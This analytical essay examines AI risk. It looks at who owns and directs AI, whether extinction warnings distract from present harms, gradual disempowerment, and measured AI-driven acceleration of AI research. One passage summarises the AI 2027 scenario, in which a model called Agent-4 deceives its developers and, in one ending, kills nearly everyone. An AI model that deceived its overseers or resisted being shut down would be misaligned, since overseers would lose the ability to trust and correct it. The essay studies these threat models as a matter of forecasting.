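If one company could cause a catastrophe, it matters who runs that company and what they want. Many critics of AI think this matters more than anything about the technology. They think AI's harms come from the people who own it, just as the harms of mills and mines came from their owners. This is the continuity view's argument from political economy, and it doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly, since a powerful owner can do more harm with a tool that spreads fast.

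### Who chooses what a machine is for

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give the fullest version of this argument in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that people can usually apply the same technical knowledge in several ways. For example, a company can use computers to replace its bookkeepers or to help them do work they couldn't do before. People with money and influence decide which, and they tend to choose what benefits them while sincerely believing that it benefits everyone. Workers share in the gains only if the new machines increase demand for their labor and the workers have enough power to bargain.

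American tax law shows how this works. Acemoglu and Johnson put the effective tax rate at over 25 percent for labor and under 5 percent for equipment and software. Suppose a task takes either $100 of labor or $110 of machinery before tax. At rates of 25 and 5 percent, the worker costs the company $125 and the machine about $116, so the company buys the machine even though it is more wasteful.

One historical case used to support this argument is the cotton gin, which Eli Whitney invented in 1793 to separate cotton fiber from its seeds. American cotton production rose from 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to 167.5 million pounds in 1820. Although the gin saved labor, it increased the demand for enslaved workers, because it made cotton so profitable that planters wanted more land and more people to pick the crop. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.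 The planters kept the gains because the law let them own the workers. The case is good evidence about who profits from a machine but weaker evidence about who chooses the direction of invention, since growers who paid wages would have wanted a gin too.

*AI Isn't a Radical Technology* (Lossin and Resnikoff, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. Lossin and Resnikoff write that car executives coined the word "automation" in the 1940s to help fight newly unionized workers, because a new machine could change a job enough to take it out of the union contract. They also describe hundreds of people in Madagascar who were paid about €90 to €100 a month to watch video and alert French supermarkets to shoplifters, work that had been presented as AI.

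Their hopeful example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers feared that studios would have software draft the scripts and then pay people much less to rewrite them. After 148 days on strike, they won considerable control over how studios use AI. Like the machinists in Norway, they changed how employers used a technology without stopping its use, but they could win this only because the studios still needed writers.

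### Objections to "AGI" and to "normal"

People who blame the owners often see the debate over superintelligence as a distraction. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the way many people reason about them. In their view, governments that assume AGI is coming stop asking which AI systems people want and ask only how to align the one they expect.

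Müller and Spielkamp also object to calculations in which even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs every present harm. The probabilities come from polls about something that has never happened, so their precision is false. The calculations also leave out rights and dignity, which are hard to quantify.

Müller and Spielkamp are right to distrust calculations with nearly infinite stakes, but people can worry about catastrophe without such calculations. Suppose someone estimates a 0.1 percent chance that a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by 2035. That is about 820 million people, so even this low estimate implies about 820,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. They could answer that the 0.1 percent is a guess. It is, but a government that ignores the risk is also relying on a guess, which it hasn't stated.

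Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, also attacks the other camp's vocabulary. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk from November, Watters (2026) argues that calling AI "normal" already concedes too much, because it places AI in a long line of inventions that people call progress and are expected to accept. Watters draws on Noble's history of machine tools, in which engineers try to meet the criteria of those in power in order to practice their profession. On this account, predictions of doom and assurances of normality both leave out the possibility of refusing AI.

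Watters is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject determinism and say that "normal" doesn't mean mundane. Watters's claim that AI still doesn't work as advertised is also hard to reconcile with its results in mathematics and programming in 2026. But the objection does identify a gap in the normal-technology essay, which mostly covers how fast AI will spread and how institutions should adapt, and much less when a school or a town should refuse it. A school can realistically refuse AI, but an army has much less room to do so because of the competitive pressure Dafoe describes.

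### What the argument explains about 2026

The argument from political economy fits several of the year's main events. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

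The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same month, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under it to form safety teams and hire outside auditors. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire.

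We can understand these events without a theory of superintelligence. The American government also restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, and towns have long fought over factories. But the events also show that "companies and states" are many actors with different interests. The government overruled a leading company, a California court found a parallel designation of Anthropic to be unconstitutional retaliation, and voters rejected buildings that the industry wanted.

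Watters (2026), in *The Work Ahead*, takes the November elections as a sign that many voters hate AI and everything it symbolizes. The data-center votes are weak evidence for this, because opponents might have raised the same objections to an aluminum smelter. They cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B.

The events also fit the discontinuity view. Someone who thinks AI will soon be decisive would expect governments to fight for control of it, and *AI 2027* describes the American government becoming closely involved with the leading company. So the year's politics are good evidence that owners and governments matter, but not that they are the only danger.

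### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often add that warnings about extinction are themselves harmful. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street by 2023, and that the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) goes further and argues that the extinction thesis functions mainly as an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power. El Louadi expects the thesis to misdirect public money, help dominant firms escape antitrust law by posing as the only credible experts on safety, and persuade the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

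Even if all this were true, it wouldn't show that the warnings are false. Sunscreen companies profit from warnings about skin cancer, but those warnings are true. The claim about distraction is still worth testing separately because, if true, it would affect how people ought to talk about AI.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the online platform Prolific. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none.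 They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second and third studies also asked how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms didn't fall consistently. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in every group thought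 AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is fairly good evidence that a scary headline doesn't make people worry less about bias or job losses. But participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterward, while real publicity continues for years. People can also worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, whereas a foundation has limited money and a Senate committee has limited time for hearings. The experiments didn't observe lobbyists, legislators or grantmakers, and as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

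The evidence about institutions is thin. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but they don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on AI's present harms. The foundation might have spent it on something unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, judge the distraction claim largely unsupported. They cite evidence that AI ethics organizations have continued to receive funding and that public interest in their work has held steady or grown. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) This evidence doesn't settle the question either. If grants for work on present harms rose from $10 million to $12 million, but would have risen to $15 million without competition from extinction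 research, then $3 million was diverted. A better test would compare funders or legislatures that took up extinction risk with similar ones that didn't.

Both sides cite California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing and imposed legal liability for catastrophic harms from the most advanced models. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite it as a sign that talk of extinction has begun to shape policy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly out of concern for the state's AI companies, while signing several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. The outcome favors Swoboda and colleagues, although a failed bill can still take up a year of activists' time.

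SB 1047 also poses a problem for Müller and Spielkamp's argument that companies find extinction a convenient risk because it doesn't threaten their business models. Talk about extinction may not have hurt OpenAI and Meta, but they opposed the bill, which would have attached legal duties to the risk.

Bareis and colleagues have a better case against the research itself. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of big technology companies. That is a serious omission in a literature about who will control the future, whether or not the literature draws attention away from other problems.

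The distraction claim's main error is to assume that concern about present harms must compete with concern about future ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms can make later catastrophes more likely. Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies coordinate badly, and governments that can't coordinate fail to handle a grave threat. Some remedies also reduce both kinds of harm. For example, an outside auditor with access to a company's models can test whether they discriminate and whether they help users build weapons. Other remedies do compete, as Swoboda and colleagues concede. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. A funder who has to choose between two such projects should compare what the next dollar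 would achieve in each.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues from political economy that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, which would be unprecedented. The paper argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's capabilities or a plot by machines.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to work, pay taxes and obey. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society without it. If AI did most of the work, institutions would no longer need people in this way, and people's deliberate steering would weaken too, since a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs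 the workers. This could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

**The economy.** In the United States, labor has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into handing AI first tasks and then decisions, because a firm that insisted on human oversight would be slower than its rivals. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement of people.

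People might not become poorer at first. Suppose the economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while household spending grows from 70 to 105. Households can buy 50 percent more, but their share of total spending has fallen from 70 percent to about 10 percent. Most producers now work for other customers, such as companies that build data centers for AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if those customers outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

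**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This safeguard was never perfect, and it would be weaker if AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a pattern passing from one AI system to another. "Sydney" was a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in another company's model. But people spread this pattern because they found it interesting, and companies now usually train it out.

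Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this need encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. They compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its citizens. The future state could also automate its police and army, leaving no officer to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

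Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three systems may not correct one another, because a remedy in one can leave people more exposed in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the economic problem, but people would then depend on the state just when it stopped depending on them. A system can also influence the ones that are supposed to correct it. Tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to shape law and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same.

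#### Objections to the argument

People's political power depends less on whether they are needed than the argument implies. Cotton planters badly needed the people they enslaved and gave them no political power. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Votes can therefore protect people whose labor nobody needs, at least in a state that still depends on its other citizens. Norway also remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969, though it was already a stable one and still taxes its workers.

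*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article about legal liability for AI agents, reassures readers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues wouldn't deny that elections might continue, but they doubt that elections would still decide much if officials relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios remain technologically deterministic, because their feedback loops all make things worse and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. History suggests that people would organize, strike and vote against the change, as many voters did over data centers in November. This is a strong objection to a smooth decline but a weaker reason for comfort, because Jedlička also thinks that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause abrupt social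 conflict. Kulveit and colleagues would add that resistance works best early, while governments and employers still need the people resisting.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most important objection, which is that if AI systems do what they are told, people are still giving the instructions. In that case, the argument shows that ordinary citizens could lose power to a few business executives, owners and officials, but it gives little reason to think that those few would lose power too.

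A defender could reply that formal power sometimes outlasts real power. British ministers act in the King's name, though he decides almost nothing. But English kings didn't lose their power without noticing. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his. The heads of leading AI companies and governments would probably notice too, because they would have AI advisers to warn them. So if AI remains obedient, rule by a small group seems more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. Such rule would still be terrible for nearly all of humanity.

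A forecaster also has to check which question this argument applies to. People could lose their influence over several decades while living comfortably, and a forecast about mass deaths by 2035 would not cover that outcome.

### Owning a system and directing it

Ownership may not bring control even in ordinary businesses, yet many writers on political economy assume that whoever owns AI can direct it. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that shareholders own large companies while managers control them. Owners can also lose control of software, even when it has no aims of its own. On August 1, 2012, faulty trading software owned by Knight Capital, an American brokerage, placed unintended orders for about 45 minutes before the firm could stop it, and Knight lost roughly $440 million. AI that acts against its developers' wishes would make this problem much worse.

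The assumption affects which remedies look sufficient. Breaking up the largest AI companies, or giving workers and voters a say in how they operate, would change who gives AI systems their orders, but that helps only if the systems obey. Even a reliably obedient AI would not protect people from a bad owner.

One estimate can include both dangers. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that owners will be able to direct advanced AI. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if they can direct it, because of how they use it, and 30 percent if they can't. The total risk is then 12 percent, with 9 points from owners and 3 from loss of control. If the chance that owners can direct AI is only 60 percent, the total rises to 18 percent, with 6 points from owners and 12 from loss of control. Two people could therefore agree completely about how companies and states behave but disagree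 about whether they are the main danger, because they disagree about how controllable AI will be.

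## Judging the argument that AI will speed up its own development

Owners will find AI harder to direct if it improves faster than they can test it. The main reason to expect such speed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The idea is about 60 years old, and for most of that time people could only argue about it, but in 2026 they began to measure it.

### From Good's machine to *AI 2027*

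The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought someone would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

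The date was wrong, and the argument also has a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine may not be able to design a much better one. Suppose successive generations improve by 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever without getting more than about 21 percent better than the starting point.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in ability within a single project. He reasoned that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, yet people have gone to the Moon, so a modest change in design can apparently make an enormous difference to ability. An AI that could rewrite its own code might make many such changes within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought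 that ability comes from a huge number of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which teams copy, buy and sell. One team would therefore rarely get far ahead of the others, and growth could speed up across the whole economy without a jump in any one project.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that no jump was needed, because before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it. Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's forecast, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the current rate.

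The scenario in *AI 2027* has no jump either. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. Its first research model, Agent-1, eventually helps the company improve its methods twice as fast as it would without AI, and in January 2027 Agent-2 raises that to three times as fast. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, but methods improve only four times as fast because programming is only part of the work. By the autumn, Agent-4 makes about a year of progress every week.

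Then the company finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving it. In one ending, the people in charge continue because a Chinese rival is close behind, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, they shut Agent-4 down and build models they can monitor, though a small committee ends up with enormous power. The argument that AI won't become superhuman overnight counters Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast, but not Christiano's or this one.

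### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

Economists use a simple equation to describe research, and it shows when feedback accelerates. Let A be the level of AI technology and E the effort that goes into research. Then:

progress per year = constant × E^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort yields only 41 percent more progress. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much past progress helps. Better tools raise it, and using up the easy ideas lowers it.

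While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, E might grow in proportion to A, and progress per year would then be proportional to A^(λ+φ). Each doubling of A has to add twice as much as the last one did, but progress per year is 2^(λ+φ) times as great, so the doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long. If λ+φ exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

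| λ+φ | Months taken by the first four doublings | Time taken by ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 | 4.7 years |
| 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 20 years |

Each doubling takes about 81 percent as long as the last when the sum is 1.3, and about 15 percent longer than the last when it is 0.8. Ten doublings multiply A by about 1,000 in every row, but they take from under 5 years to 20. AI still helps to improve itself in the bottom row, so a company can truthfully say that its AI builds AI even if no explosion follows.

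Taken literally, a sum of 1.3 would produce infinitely many doublings within 5.3 years. In *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) discuss this kind of growth. They credit Ray Solomonoff with first applying it to AI in 1985, and note that in finite systems something normally slows the growth long before it becomes infinite. The curve then bends into an S shape, but nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

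The equation also doesn't show how much a doubling of A improves what AI can do. Genewein and colleagues use "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the methods that run on it. A model with twice the effective compute may be only slightly better at running a company or planning an experiment. They write that if effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, ability could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

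Bottlenecks can hold back the loop even if AI becomes very good at most research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 of them 100 times faster but can't speed up the other 10. The 90 hours shrink to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times faster. Even if AI did the 90 hours of work instantly, the project would be only 10 times faster. But bottlenecks can shrink. If researchers then cut the other 10 hours to one, the project would take 1.9 hours, and the speedup would rise from about 9 times to about 53.

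### Measuring the loop at Anthropic

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI research. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan et al.), describes a split between people who thought full automation was on its way and people who saw AI as "a mundane extension of existing software tools", though better evidence is now available.

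Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

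The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

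METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. So if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI's help. Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on AI companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticizing redactions.

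The public data also fit a less dramatic explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted them and found a good fit with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. This matters because a company benefits from moving to a larger model only once, while feedback would keep speeding up development. But a jump can't fully explain the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone could argue for a jump by looking only at public models, but not after counting the unreleased models in METR's data.

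In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra works backward from METR's estimate to ask how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.) The reasoning has four steps:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on methods. Compute is growing no faster than before, so methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
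2. Better methods come from researchers' labor and from experiments, which also use compute. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase now has to be larger than it was at the start, perhaps 10 times.
4. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close.

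Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If the estimate is right, AI is already an extraordinary help, and the "mundane" view of 2025 is hard to defend. But the estimate also implies that ten times the labor only doubled the pace. In the equation above, Cotra's second step amounts to setting λ at 0.5, so feedback would accelerate only if φ were above 0.5. The public evidence doesn't show whether φ is that high. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

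A forecaster can be fairly confident that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but much less confident that the speedup will grow. If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then held steady, ten years of progress would still take five years.

### Task lengths on tests and at work

METR's other finding concerns the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR gives models a set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace it grows tenfold each year,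 and would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. So the doubling time has almost halved, as we would expect if λ+φ exceeded 1. But over those years companies also came to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming. That change could have shortened the doubling time even if AI wasn't speeding up its own development.

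The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that changing how METR handles uncertainty about human completion times moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

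Equal multiples also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made progress look too fast in earlier years, but not since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

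A larger doubt is that tests with checkable answers may not resemble research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the results of some tasks METR added that require judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Deciding what to test is a large part of AI research, so it might be the 10 hours that AI can't yet speed up in the bottleneck example.

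In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam makes the fullest case that the tests mislead. Naam compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI, using a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, while the internal data give estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark figure is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one. The task length estimated from OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

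The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high, because METR's November results reached only about 27 hours at a 50 percent success rate, and a model's horizon at 80 percent is shorter. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some requests at work are also impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfill, as Naam's critics have objected. If 15 percent of requests are like that, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and if more than 20 percent are, it cannot reach 80 percent at all. These corrections could greatly shrink the gap, but it seems too large for them to eliminate.

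Naam's evidence undermines the claim that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of a researcher's ordinary work unsupervised. It counts less against METR's finding about Anthropic, because AI can speed up research without long horizons. An engineer who gives AI hundreds of 12-minute jobs a day may get far more done, but the time the engineer has to choose and check those jobs then limits the gain. This difference between research speed and task length explains how Mowshowitz can say that research is speeding up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, while Naam finds that task lengths at OpenAI are less than a hundredth of what that scenario implies.

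### Superintelligence by 2030?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, was a prominent doubter. For a year and a half he had argued that models are less useful than they look because they can't learn on the job. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

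Patel begins with signs that the loop has started, citing METR's estimate and figures from AI companies. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day in one summer. The OpenAI figure measures usage, so it doesn't show how much the researchers gained.

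He then argues from mathematics, where in about three years AI went from adding unreliably to solving famous open problems. It did so mainly by persisting and by connecting ideas from different fields, and it still rarely comes up with deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works and can find out by running it. AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before its publication in 2017, because most of the ideas already existed.

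The transformer example is less persuasive than the rest because its combination of ideas looks obvious only in hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had to choose it from thousands of others.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers critics, including a reader who uses AI every day at work and said he saw no sign of AI speeding up its own development. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he argues that AI needs to be excellent only at AI research, because better learning methods then improve AI everywhere. The transformer, for example, was built for translation but turned out to work for images too.

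Cindy Wu objects that before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures what we want and that the AI can't cheat on, which Wu thinks is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cites a study he funded of models built with data and designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. They didn't need experts in other fields for that, so an AI that could do AI research might be able to improve the data too.

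This answers the part of Wu's objection that concerns data. METR's result supports Wu on measures, since designing good tests of AI is the task on which the models produced nothing useful. People devised the measures Patel cites, and companies would need new ones as models mastered those. METR also warns that models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks.

Patel's forecast also requires a much larger speedup than anyone has measured. He imagines one year bringing as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. On Cotra's assumptions, going six times as fast would require methods to improve about 8.5 to 11 times as fast as they once did, which would take 70 to 120 times the original research labor, even before the easy ideas ran out. AI might supply that labor, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its hardware allows, but the copies would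 compete with experiments for that hardware.

### What could slow the loop

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. Hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and methods become 3 times as efficient. (The product is 11.25, which they round down.) If this lasted another decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. They take that possibility seriously, but they also describe several frictions that could slow progress:

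- **Money.** Spending that grew 2.5 times a year would be about 9,500 times higher after ten years. Starting from $100 billion a year, it would reach roughly $950 trillion, several times what the whole world now produces.
- **Diminishing returns.** Each equal step in ability might take ten times as much compute as the step before.
- **Data.** Companies could run out of good text to train on, although models may be able to learn from data they generate themselves in simulations and in the real world.
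- **Costlier models.** More capable AI may need much more compute to run, which would leave fewer copies to do research.
- **Human work.** Tasks that only people can do would hold up everything that depends on them, and companies would have a growing incentive to automate those tasks too.

The limit on money is the most certain, because no industry can outgrow the world economy for long. But it doesn't come soon enough to rule out a fast loop in the next few years, and it wouldn't stop AI from getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given piece of AI work to fall by three-quarters each year, even if spending doesn't grow. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

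Another friction is that researchers crowd around popular ideas, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk, though not one specific to AI research. Crowding would lower λ in the equation, since much of the extra effort would duplicate other work.

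People can also choose to slow AI development. On September 12, during METR's visit, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Whether his competitors would slow down too is the coordination problem discussed earlier.

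### Faster research and power over the world

Faster research isn't the same as control of the world, though people who expect an intelligence explosion sometimes treat it that way. A company whose AI does a century of research in a year would have remarkable designs, but it would still need factories, electricity, permits and people willing to cooperate. TSMC began building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. Better engineering could shorten such projects, though some of the time goes to pouring concrete, installing machines and waiting for suppliers. Genewein and colleagues similarly write that a superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent and might not be able to cure aging or restore the climate.

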